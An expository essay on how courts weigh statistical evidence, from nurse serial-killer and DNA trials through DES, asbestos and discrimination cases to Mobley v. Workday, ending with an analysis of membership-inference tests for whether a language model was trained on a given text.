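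A deeper fault was that Elffers used the same data twice. The pattern on the children's ward had made people suspect de Berk, and he then treated it as fresh evidence against her. His factor of 27 was meant to correct for this, but Meester and colleagues point out that he could as reasonably have counted every nurse in the Netherlands. With 100,000 nurses working similar shifts, the figure for the children's ward would be about 1 in 90. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong got 1 in 46 from Elffers's data by allowing for some nurses to meet more incidents than others for innocent reasons.

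No formula could correct the biased counts in the de Berk case. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021) report in *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* that medical experts classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, because de Berk had been there. As suspicion of her grew, people found more incidents. The appeal court upheld her conviction in 2004 and said its verdict involved no calculation of probability, but it plainly relied on the raw counts. De Berk was acquitted at a retrial in 2010, after new medical evidence had undermined the claim that she poisoned a patient.

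Selection after the fact is easy with AI models because running another test costs very little. Suppose a publisher runs a test with a 1% false positive rate on 1,000 novels, none of which the developer used. About ten will test positive. If the publisher sues over those ten and doesn't mention the other 990, the court sees ten positive results from an accurate test, and all ten are wrong. The results are much more useful if the court knows how many novels the publisher tested. If 60 of the 1,000 had tested positive, only about ten would be false positives, so about five in six of the positive results would be right. The full count also gives the court a rough base rate, which it would otherwise have to guess.

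Litigants can select prompts in the same way. A model that never saw a novel may still complete some of its sentences correctly because they are predictable. If that happens for one prompt in 500, a claimant who tries 5,000 prompts can expect about ten matches, which look impressive if the court doesn't hear about the other 4,990 prompts. A developer could likewise show the court only the prompts that produced no match. Each side should therefore have to hand over a log of every prompt it tried.

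Suspicion can also affect the count when people grade a model's answers. Reviewers who know that a chatbot belongs to a company under investigation may be quicker to call a borderline reply dangerous. Green and colleagues recommend that pathologists judge whether a death is suspicious before they learn who was on duty. They leave it to others to say whether their advice applies outside medical cases, but this part plainly does, because reviewers can grade replies from several chatbots without knowing which company made each one.

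### Explanations that nobody considered

Even if Elffers had done his calculation correctly, it would have tested only whether chance could explain the incidents. Ruling out chance would still leave explanations other than murder. Green and colleagues list innocent reasons why de Berk might have been present at more deaths than other nurses. In one hospital they describe, most recorded deaths happen in the morning, when the most nurses are on duty. A conscientious nurse checks her patients more often, so she notices deaths during her own shift that a careless nurse would leave for the next shift to find. Around the time de Berk qualified for harder work, managers also began moving babies with genetic defects from intensive care to her ward.

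Investigators often miss such causes. When babies died in a cluster on a Toronto ward, suspicion fell on a nurse, and people learned only later that new latex products in the feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. At de Berk's trial, the judges asked her to explain the deaths, and she could not. In the Clark case, the contrast between cot death and murder left out natural death from a cause doctors could have identified, such as the infection that the undisclosed tests suggested.

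Suppose a health chatbot gives twice as many dangerous answers after its developer releases a new version, an increase far too large to be chance. The new version may be worse. But the release may also have attracted sicker users who ask harder questions, much as the transfers changed the patients on de Berk's ward. Or the company that runs the app may have changed the instructions it adds to every conversation. Giving both versions the same questions and instructions would show whether the new version itself is worse, provided the developer has kept the old one.

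### Teaching Bayes' rule to a jury

At Denis Adams's rape trial, the defence tried to prevent such mistakes by teaching the jury Bayes' rule. According to The Open University, the only evidence linking Adams to the crime was a DNA match that a prosecution expert put at 1 in 200 million. The victim had described a man aged 20 to 25. Adams was 37, she did not pick him out of a line-up, and he had an alibi.

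The defence worried that the prosecution's DNA figure of 1 in 200 million would overwhelm the other evidence, so it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jurors how to combine the DNA with the evidence in Adams's favour. He suggested starting from the number of men in the area, then estimating how probable each item, such as the alibi, would be if Adams was guilty and if he was innocent. The defence also argued that a DNA match might be as common as 1 in 2 million. Balding reports that on the defence's assumptions the final odds of guilt could be as low as 3 to 1, or 75%. If that result used the 1 in 2 million figure, the prosecution's figure would raise the odds to 300 to 1, or 99.7%, so the dispute over the DNA figure mattered more than the choice of formula.

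A jury convicted Denis Adams of rape in 1995. In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the trial judge had summed up the Bayesian evidence badly. The appeal judges also criticised the evidence itself. They said jurors might agree on how strong an item was and still give it different percentages, and that an average of their numbers would represent nobody's view. They thought jurors should rely on common sense and their knowledge of the world. At the retrial, the defence and prosecution agreed on a form with spaces for each juror's own estimates, and the court handed out calculators. The jury convicted him again. In 1997 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and ruled that theorems like Bayes' should stay out of straightforward rape trials because they confused and distracted the jury, according to the LCCSA's summary of *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997).

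Balding, writing before that last ruling, agreed that formulas might do jurors more harm than good. But he doubted that anyone had a better alternative, and thought it troubling to deny jurors the only method that experts widely regard as satisfactory. After the ruling, juries in cases like this one would have to weigh a DNA figure against an alibi without that method.

### Statistics, or statistics done badly?

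The Collins and Clark trials can be read as a reason to keep such numbers out of court, because in both the jury heard an objection or a warning and convicted anyway. The Collins court doubted that many jurors could resist a figure for probable guilt. Tribe later described much the same worry as the "dwarfing of soft variables", in which numbers overshadow evidence that is hard to quantify. But a court can admit such a number and still refuse to convict on it, as the judge did in the 1988 trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse. An epidemiologist testified that the odds of so many cardiac arrests happening by chance on her shifts were 1 in 100 trillion, but nobody had seen her harm a patient. The judge acquitted her because the evidence at most placed her at the scene.

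The other reading is that the calculations were at fault. The Collins court saw no basic conflict between law and mathematics, and critics used probability correctly to show what was wrong with the figures against Clark and de Berk. Leaving out a calculation doesn't stop a court from relying on statistics. The Dutch appeal court dropped the 1 in 342 million figure but still convicted de Berk using counts that nobody had properly analysed. Ignoring statistics can also let real crimes go undetected. Colleagues of the English doctor Harold Shipman noticed unusually many deaths among his patients, but when the police first investigated him in 1998, they found too little evidence to charge him. They later found altered wills and medical records, and a jury convicted him of 15 murders. Statisticians have since argued that routine monitoring of death rates would have exposed him years earlier.

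For claims about AI models, the second reading is more persuasive. Nobody could have checked how many couples like the Collinses drove through Los Angeles in 1964, and nobody could rerun the shifts in The Hague. But an expert who says that a test wrongly flags 1% of books can run the test again, in front of the other side's expert, on thousands of books whose history is known. If she can't or won't do that, the court has a good reason to exclude her figure, as the judges in Clark's second appeal thought the trial court should have excluded Meadow's.

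## When has the law accepted statistics in place of individual proof?

In 1945 Betty Smith lost her case because she could not show whose bus had made her swerve. In 1980 California's highest court let Judith Sindell sue the drug companies even though she could not show which of them had made the pill that gave her cancer. Krauss thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to decisions like Sindell's. He points out that civil courts accept statistics alone when the harm is collective or when nobody can tell who caused it, although most scholars hold that they should never decide a case by themselves. He adds that courts' use of a practice does not justify it, but that it counts for something if they adopted it for good reasons.

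### One drug, two hundred makers

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California voted four to three to let Sindell's claim against five drug companies proceed, although by the time she sued she could not find out which company had made her mother's tablets. Her mother had taken DES, a synthetic oestrogen, during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Doctors later linked the drug to cancers in the daughters of women who had taken it. Some 200 companies had sold DES.

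The court started from its own decision in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the source of the names in Thomson's shotgun example. Two hunters had fired carelessly towards Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. Neither hunter was more than 50% likely to have fired it, so under the ordinary rule Summers would have lost against both. The court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. That rule did not quite fit Sindell's case, because perhaps none of her five defendants had made the tablets her mother took. The court therefore based liability on market share. A company that had sold 20% of the DES in the relevant market would pay 20% of Sindell's damages, unless it proved that it could not have made the tablets. One company had already left the case by showing that it made no DES until after Sindell was born.

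Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, objected that the claimants could win without proof that any defendant had "caused or even probably caused" their injuries. The majority said it was only shifting the burden of proof, but Richardson thought this guaranteed the claimants' victory, since the companies were no better able than Sindell to find out who had made the tablets.

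Later decisions narrowed the rule in California. Sindell had to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, and in 1985 the Supreme Court of California ruled that suing a single company with 10% of national sales was not enough. In 1988 it ruled that each company owes only its own share, so a woman who sues companies with 60% of the market recovers 60% of her loss. Courts in Illinois, Iowa and Missouri rejected market-share liability. In 1989 New York's highest court went further than California's and held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy must pay damages in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it can prove that it did not make the claimant's tablets. The court based liability on the risk each company created.

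### Liability at 15%

British judges met the same difficulty with asbestos. Mesothelioma is a cancer that usually develops decades after a person breathes in asbestos fibres. Many of the men who had it had been carelessly exposed by several employers. One medical theory of the time held that a single fibre could start the disease, so perhaps only one employer had caused it, but no test could show which. A man whom two employers had exposed equally could show at most a 50% chance that a particular one had caused his disease.

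In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, held that it was enough for a claimant to show that an employer had materially increased his risk of mesothelioma. Lord Bingham accepted that this might be unjust to an employer who had not caused the disease, but thought the injustice "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, the Lords limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that for mesothelioma within months, so a victim can again recover full damages from any one employer, which must then pursue the others for their shares.

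*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) went furthest. Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a factory that released small amounts of asbestos, and she had also breathed the low levels in the air of any industrial town. The trial judge estimated that the general air gave her a risk of 24 in a million and that the factory raised it to about 28.4 in a million, so about 15% of her risk came from the factory. The company argued that her daughter, who brought the claim, should have to show that the factory had at least doubled the risk. The UK Supreme Court rejected this argument and held the company liable in full.

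A strict legal probabilist would reject that result as firmly as Thomson would, because the company probably did not cause the disease. The decision makes sense only if the court changed what a claimant must prove. Nobody doubted that the factory had increased Costello's risk, and under the Fairchild rule that was enough for liability.

### Ross on the wrong of refusing

In *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, Ross uses the DES and asbestos cases to argue that courts should sometimes find liability on statistics alone. He defines an epistemic gap as a case in which a party has certainly suffered a wrongful harm and whoever caused it belongs to a definite group, but the victim cannot identify the culprit with ordinary evidence. If courts refuse statistics in such cases, the victims always bear the injustice, because all their claims fail.

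Ross defends the courts' choice on three grounds. The first is corrective justice, which concerns putting right what one party has done to another. If each DES maker pays according to its market share, then over all the claims each pays for roughly the harm it did, whereas rejecting the claims leaves every victim with nothing. The second is distributive justice, since the losses fall on large companies and not on sick labourers. The third is incentives, since some employers had not even provided showers for workers caked in asbestos dust, and they would have had no legal reason to do so if the lack of causal evidence always protected them.

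Ross then extends the argument to the blue bus case. He imagines a Monopoly Bus Company that runs the only regular service on a route where one bus in 10,000 belongs to anyone else. He expects most people would hold the company liable, even though this evidence, like the 80% share, lacks a causal link and sensitivity. He cites an experiment by Wright and colleagues (1996) in which mock jurors' reluctance largely disappeared at 99.9%. If that is right, the ordinary blue bus case is only a weaker version of a claim that people accept.

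Ross admits that the DES and bus cases differ in an important way. Every DES maker had been negligent, so a court could at worst make a negligent company pay for harm another maker caused. In the bus case only one driver was negligent, so a court might make a company pay that had done nothing wrong. Ross answers that companies with similar safety standards impose risk in proportion to the number of buses they run, and that a company with better standards can prove it. He adds that bus companies could fit trackers and so are partly responsible for the missing evidence. The tracker argument is stronger, because courts do not ordinarily make a company pay for the risk of a negligent accident that remains when it runs many buses carefully.

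Defenders of individual proof can also answer that the courts changed the rules on what a claimant must prove. The California court never found that Abbott had made the tablets Sindell's mother took, and the British judges never found that one employer's fibre had caused the disease. They applied the new rules to facts that ordinary evidence established, such as sales figures and years of employment. On this reading, someone who thinks a verdict requires knowledge or normic support can accept both decisions. Ross acknowledges that lawyers disagree about how to interpret the asbestos judgments, and he says his argument does not depend on the answer. That is fair as far as justice is concerned, since the victims receive the money either way. But because this reading is available, the cases are better evidence for changing the rules of liability than for treating a bare percentage as proof.

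Legislatures can also set up schemes that pay victims without blaming anyone in particular. Ross replies that courts have to decide the cases in front of them and cannot set up such a scheme. In 2014 the UK Parliament set one up, funded by a levy on insurers, for people with mesothelioma who can trace neither a liable employer nor its insurer.

### Averages for a workforce

In the DES cases, statistics linked one victim to many possible wrongdoers. Group lawsuits often involve instead one defendant and thousands of people it may have harmed to different degrees.

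Workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Iowa had to put on and take off protective gear, and the company did not pay them for all of that time. Federal law entitles employees to extra pay for hours worked beyond 40 a week, but Tyson had kept no record of how long the gear took. An expert for the workers filmed 744 instances and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in two departments and about 21 in another. A second expert added these averages to each person's recorded hours to determine who had worked more than 40 hours. The jury awarded the more than 3,300 workers a total of about $2.9 million.

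The US Supreme Court upheld the workers' overtime award in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). The Court asked whether each worker could have relied on the same sample if he had sued alone. He could, because the Court had held in 1946 that employees may fill gaps in the evidence with reasonable inferences when their employer has broken its duty to keep records. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but worried about how to divide the award. The jury had awarded less than half of what the experts calculated, so nobody knew what average time it had accepted, or which workers had exceeded 40 hours a week on that average and were owed a share.

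The Court had rejected a much larger group action in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). About 1.5 million women alleged that the retailer discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Wal-Mart left those decisions largely to local managers, and the women offered regional statistics, some 120 personal accounts and testimony from a sociologist who thought the company's culture was open to bias. The sociologist could not say whether stereotyped thinking had influenced 0.5% or 95% of the company's decisions. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the women's claims shared no question that could be decided for all of them at once. All nine justices rejected a plan, which the majority opinion called "Trial by Formula", to examine a sample of the women's claims and apply the success rate and average award to everyone else.

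The decisions are compatible because Tyson's workers did similar tasks in similar gear at one plant, so an average for the group was reasonable evidence about each of them. A manager's decision in one Wal-Mart store was poor evidence about a decision by a different manager in another state. An AI model is more like the Tyson plant in this respect. If a thousand people question the same version of a chatbot with the same settings, one program answers them all, so a sample of its answers is evidence about the rest. This no longer holds once customers configure the model differently or the developer changes it.

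### Two or three standard deviations

Discrimination law goes further than the wage and DES cases because it lets statistics serve as evidence of the wrong itself. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the federal government accused a district near St Louis of refusing to hire Black teachers. The US Supreme Court said that large statistical disparities alone can, in a proper case, establish an initial case of systematic discrimination, which the employer must then answer.

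Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15, or 3.7%, were Black. To judge whether that was low, the Court needed to know how many Black teachers race-blind hiring would have produced. The calculation treats each hire as a random draw from the available teachers. If a proportion p of those teachers are Black, the expected number among n hires is np, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically varies by chance, is √(np(1 − p)).

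| Available teachers | Share who were Black | Expected among 405 hires | Standard deviation | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 4.7 | 1.7 standard deviations |
| County and city together | 15.4% | 62 | 7.3 | 6.5 standard deviations |

The Court had said earlier that year, in a case about jury selection, that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" makes chance a suspect explanation. By that measure, the district's hiring looked discriminatory only if the comparison included the city's teachers. The city's schools were trying to keep a teaching staff that was half Black, which might have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether to include the city's teachers, a reference class problem that the formula could not solve.

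Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about one time in 20, and more than three about one time in 370. Reading either figure as the probability that the employer is innocent would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The law reduces the danger by letting the employer rebut the statistics, for instance by showing that the comparison included people unqualified for the job.

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court held that once the government proves a pattern of discrimination, a court may presume that each rejected applicant was a victim, and the employer must show otherwise. The statistics do not settle any one applicant's claim, but the employer loses if there is no further evidence.

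### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, is trying to apply this model to an AI vendor. Workday sells employers recruitment software, and some of its features use AI to score or rank applicants. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Mobley needed no statistics beyond his own record of rejections to get his case started. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but allowed his claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. She relied on the number and timing of his rejections, including one that arrived outside business hours and within an hour of his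 application.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance and only luck mattered, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. But someone rejected by one employer is more likely to be rejected by the next, so the true share must be higher, and with so many applicants there will be many such people. The record of rejections was enough for a plausible complaint but would be far too little for a verdict.

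At trial the claimants would have to show a significant disparity for the protected group, identify the practice responsible and prove that it caused the disparity. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, let applicants over 40 try to prove this together. Judge Lin quoted a passage from the Wal-Mart decision that allows a group action when an employer has put every applicant through the same biased test. She treated Workday's AI recommendation system as a policy of this kind, and held that whether it disadvantages older people has one answer for the whole group. Workday objected that the system's effect would vary between employers. She replied that this is true of nearly every large case of this kind, and does not matter at this early stage if statistics can show the net effect. She held that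 individual qualifications could wait until the court considered damages.

That ruling only let the applicants notify others. More than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim, and in September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify wider classes for race, sex, age and disability. In its response of 10 November, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the three features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the data the parties exchanged does not include age, so the claimants' expert did not analyse it, and that the expert offered no opinion on causation. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

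Workday argues that the claimants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed AI feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If older applicants fared equally badly with and without the AI, their rejections would have a likelihood ratio of about 1 and would be no evidence against the software. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, and the people who joined the lawsuit are not a random sample. It would be more useful to compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers, before and after those employers switched the feature on. This is probably possible, since Workday hosts the applications and Lin has suggested using graduation dates to estimate age.

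### All or nothing, or a share

Market-share liability divides the damages, whereas the usual civil rule awards all or nothing. Suppose 100 claimants have each lost $10,000, and there is a 60% chance, on the evidence, that the defendant caused any given loss. Suppose also that the defendant caused exactly 60 of the losses, though nobody can tell which. A court could award everyone the full amount because 60% is above the 50% threshold, reject all the claims because the evidence is purely statistical, or award everyone $6,000.

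| | Pay all in full | Reject all | Pay 60% to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the defendant but paid too little | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Not harmed by the defendant but paid | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total the defendant pays | $1,000,000 | $0 | $600,000 |
| Sum of all the errors | $400,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |

Paying every claimant in full makes the fewest errors and the smallest total error. Under proportional damages every award is wrong, since 60 people receive $4,000 too little and 40 receive $6,000 too much. But proportional damages are the only rule under which the defendant's total payment equals the harm it did. They also spread the errors, so every claimant the defendant harmed receives something.

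Proportional damages have a greater advantage when the probability is below a half. If the defendant had caused 40 of the 100 losses, the ordinary rule would reject every claim, whereas proportional damages would make the defendant pay $400,000. Under the ordinary rule, a company that always kept its share of the risk at 40% could go on harming people without ever paying. Deterrence is therefore a strong reason to prefer proportional damages, although accuracy in the individual case is a reason to prefer the ordinary rule.

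Ross's treatment of the blue bus shows the same tension. He gives the Blue Bus Company 65% of the buses and a Red Bus Company 35%, and proposes that they split the damages for each accident in those proportions. He points out that the innocent company would then pay either 35% or 65% of the loss, which is better than leaving the victim with all of it. But making the Blue Bus Company pay everything would charge the wrong company less on average, 35% of the loss against about 46%. His better argument is that over many accidents, the split makes each company pay for roughly the harm it caused.

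The result depends largely on what caused the other 40 losses. If other negligent companies caused them and also pay their shares, every claimant receives the full $10,000, and the only remaining errors are about which company paid whom. The DES rule is meant to work this way. If bad luck caused them, as ordinary air probably caused Costello's illness, 40 people are compensated for losses nobody was responsible for, and the other 60 remain underpaid.

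Courts have been reluctant to extend proportional damages. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), the trial judge found that a hospital's delay had deprived an injured boy of a 25% chance of avoiding a disability, and awarded him 25% of the damages. The House of Lords gave him nothing for the disability, because his fall had probably made it inevitable. In 2008, however, the highest court in Massachusetts, which had rejected Betty Smith's claim, allowed proportional damages when a doctor's negligence reduces a patient's chance of survival.

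One reason for caution is that proportional damages have no lower limit. In the earlier example of the 1,000 novels, 875 tested negative, though the developer had used 20 of them. Each of those 875 authors has a 2.3% chance of a good claim. Under strict proportionality, each would receive 2.3% of a licence fee, which could easily be less than the cost of calculating it.

### What the accepted cases have in common

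In the DES and asbestos cases, the claim assumed or the evidence showed that every defendant had behaved wrongly, and courts used statistics only to match wrongdoers with victims. Tyson's failure to pay for the time was likewise the same for the whole group. Hazelwood is the exception because the statistics were evidence of the wrongdoing itself. The Court there asked for a gap that chance would rarely produce and let the employer explain it.

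The missing evidence was also not the claimants' fault. Sindell could not have kept her mother's pill bottle from before she was born, medical science could not trace a fibre to its source, and Tyson had failed to record the minutes. The organisers of Cohen's rodeo fail this condition because they chose not to issue tickets. Defendants could also usually rebut the figures, except under New York's DES rule.

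Market share was also a fair guide to risk because the companies had made DES to the same formula. It would be a poor guide for, say, a fake video made with an unknown AI tool, because some tools refuse such requests far more often than others, and a developer whose tool usually refuses is less at fault.

The author in the 90% crawl meets most of these conditions, since the developer admits what it did and failed to keep the list of pages. But some maker of DES certainly injured Sindell, whereas the author may not have been wronged at all. In that respect, the author is like a worker at the Tyson plant who may or may not have worked more than 40 hours in a week.

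Her position improves if all the authors in the crawl sue together. The developer then certainly wronged nine in ten of them, and a court could order it to pay 90% of the fees for the whole crawl. This also removes the odd incentive that an all-or-nothing rule created, because a developer that used 51% of the pages would pay for 51%. Roberts's worry would remain, since no one could tell whose pages the program used, and the court would have to give every author 90% of a fee, knowing that one in ten was owed nothing.

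## Can a statistical test show that a model was trained on a particular work?

The novelist's test in the earlier examples caught 80% of the novels a developer had used and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. Those figures were invented, and real tests of language models usually do much worse. Some researchers argue that nobody can know how often such a test is wrong about a commercial model.

### From a model's loss to a verdict

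Membership inference looks for the rise in probability that training gives to a text. The tester runs a text through the model and calculates the model's loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual token. The negative logarithm is 0.69 for a probability of 1/2 and 4.61 for a probability of 1/100, so a low loss means that the model predicted the text well.

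The simplest test flags a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a set threshold. This mostly measures how predictable the text is. A formulaic thriller that the developer never used might have a loss of 2.1, while a strange poem that the developer did use might have a loss of 4.0, so any threshold high enough to flag the poem would also flag the thriller.

A better test uses a reference model, a similar model trained without the text in question. Suppose the reference model's loss is 2.1 on the thriller and 4.3 on the poem. Both models have the same loss on the thriller, so its low loss is no evidence of training. The developer's model has a lower loss on the poem than the reference model does, which suggests that the developer trained on it. The strongest tests use many similar models, some trained with the text and some without, and calculate how much more probable the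 observed loss is under the first group than under the second. The result is a likelihood ratio for that text.

Most of these tests need the probability of every token, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, devised a test that needs only the model's text output. It gives the model the opening of a document, collects many continuations and measures how much of the real ending they reproduce. They applied it to several closed OpenAI models and found newer ones, such as GPT-4o, harder to test. In some trials, they compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which they presumed were in the training data, with articles from 2023 or later, and they acknowledge that this gap in dates may distort the results.

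### Why the false positive rate is so hard to measure

Differences like that gap in dates are part of a more general objection. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a claimant has to show that her test would rarely flag a text the developer had not used, and that she cannot show this for a large commercial model.

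The argument starts with the null hypothesis, the assumption that a statistical test tries to rule out. If the developer collected a dataset containing the author's novel and then tossed a coin to decide whether to delete the novel before training, the null hypothesis would be that the developer deleted it. The false positive rate is the probability that the test would flag the novel anyway, given the randomness in training. To measure it, someone would have to train many models on the same data without the novel and run the test on each. An outsider doesn't know the data or the training procedure, and even the developer would find it prohibitively expensive to train a large model repeatedly.

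Experts therefore usually keep the one model they have and run the test on other books that the developer cannot have used, counting how many it flags. Zhang and colleagues use an invented example to show that this can badly understate the false positive rate. Suppose that a model trained without the novel is equally likely to have a loss of 0 or 1 on it, and has a loss of exactly 1 on every other unused book. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 never flags the other books, so its false positive rate seems to be zero, but the rate for this novel is 50%.

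Whether a test detects a work can depend partly on luck in training. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to study the strongest kind of test. For many texts in the training data, the result was close to random and could change with the random order in which the program used the data. The test might therefore flag only one of two developers who trained on the same novel in the same way.

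Testing other books can still show a court how often the test errs on books like the author's novel, provided the novel is typical of the group. The expert therefore has to find comparable books that the model was not trained on, and Zhang and colleagues think none of the usual ways of finding them works.

### Later books and unpublished drafts

Books published after the developer stopped collecting data are the easiest to rule out as training data, but they differ from older books in ways that have nothing to do with training. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight published sets of texts used to evaluate membership tests. For each set, a simple program that made no use of a language model separated the texts labeled as used in training from those labeled as unused better than the best published test did. On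 a set of Wikipedia pages, the best published test identified 43.2% of the used texts at a 5% false positive rate, while a program that checked only which words a page contained identified 94.7%. The same kind of program also beat the best published test on a set that compared well-known books with books first published in 2023 or later.

So a test that seems accurate on such sets may be detecting only a text's age. An expert who reports that her test flagged just 1% of this year's novels has shown little about how often it would wrongly flag novels from 2015.

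One remedy is to compare works published just before the cut-off date with works published just after it. But Das and colleagues found that even papers published a month apart can differ. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a phrase linked to a conference deadline that month. The remedy also helps only authors who published at the right time. And if the developer copied the source a year before its official cut-off date, the test would find no trace of works published just before that date, even though the developer had used all the older ones.

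Another proposal is to compare the published text with the author's unreleased drafts. Drafts have the same subject and nearly the same date, but Zhang and colleagues see two problems. The final version is usually more polished, so a model may assign it a higher probability even without having seen it. The bigger problem is that publishing a book changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its data but trains on Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites. Its model will still assign the "Harry Potter" text a higher probability than the same text about Leo Osborne, so the test will wrongly indicate that the developer used the books. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained on an internet where everyone had written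 about Leo Osborne.

This objection is much stronger for Harry Potter than for a novel with three reviews. Zhang and colleagues show that a claimant cannot guarantee a low false positive rate. A positive result can still be useful evidence, since Bayes' rule can work with an estimated rate. But under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), US federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when they decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. An expert who reports a 1% false positive rate should be ready to explain which texts the rate covers and why the claimant's book is one of them.

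The objection is also hard to overcome with better access, because anyone with enough access to retrain the model without the novel could normally search the training files for it. Zhang and colleagues recommend other kinds of evidence, such as canaries and verbatim extraction.

### An experiment with a twin model

In October 2026 researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology published an experiment that comes close to the comparison Zhang and colleagues consider out of reach for commercial models. The experiment was possible because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models and the order in which it used that data. The researchers chose a version of OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights, which the institute had trained on 4 trillion tokens and then, in a second stage, on another 50 billion.

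The KTH researchers reran the second stage, replacing a small part of the data with their own documents. The institute's original run used the same data in the same order apart from those replacements, so it served as a control, showing what the model would have been like without the new documents.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes an experiment with 7,814 pairs of documents, nearly all of them real texts. Most were arXiv research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and in how difficult they were for the model beforehand. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document was new to the model and went in only once. The researchers checked that documents were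 new by searching the earlier training data for shared passages of 40 words or more.

Training on a document raised the probability of its tokens about 2.2% more, on average, than the probability of its partner's tokens. The document used for training gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs, far too many to be due to chance. When the researchers used the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUC of 0.767. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen member (a text from the training data) above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

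A court, however, has to decide about a single document. When the researchers set the threshold so that the test flagged 1% of the non-members, it caught only 3.8% of the members. At a 0.1% false positive rate it caught about 0.2%. The 85.4% figure for pairs is much higher because the tester knows that exactly one of two similar documents was used and only has to say which. An author has one document and no such guarantee, and the gains varied so much between documents that the average gain was hard to detect in any one of them.

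Two changes improved the test. Standardising each document's score, by dividing it by an estimate of its random noise, raised the share caught to 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised it to 16.5% with the plain score and 31.4% with the standardised one. Separate thresholds helped because research papers scored highly whether or not the model had been trained on them, so a single threshold was too strict for everything else.

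These gains were uneven. With separate thresholds, the plain score caught 52% of the StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of the research papers. The standardised score caught 12.5% of the papers. The experiment included no novels, but a novel is probably more like a long paper than a short post.

The test detected papers much more often when they were repeated in the training data. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 6% of research papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% of those that appeared four times and 79% of those that appeared eight times. The figures for repeated papers are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs. They suggest that a popular novel with copies all over the web would be much easier to detect than an obscure one. But popular novels also have the most reviews and fan sites, so they are the hardest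 to test fairly.

### What a positive result is worth

A test that flags 3.8% of members and 1% of non-members has a likelihood ratio of 3.8. If the prior probability that the developer used the author's work is 10%, a positive result turns odds of 1 to 9 into 3.8 to 9, a probability of about 30%. If the prior is 50%, a positive result raises it to about 79%. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of the test, all at a 1% false positive rate.

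| Version of the test | Members caught | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 10% prior | Probability from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference model, best score | 1.6% | 1.6 | 15% | 62% |
| Twin, plain score | 3.8% | 3.8 | 30% | 79% |
| Twin, standardised score | 8.8% | 8.8 | 49% | 90% |
| Twin, standardised score, separate thresholds | 31.4% | 31.4 | 78% | 97% |
| The same, research papers only | 12.5% | 12.5 | 58% | 93% |

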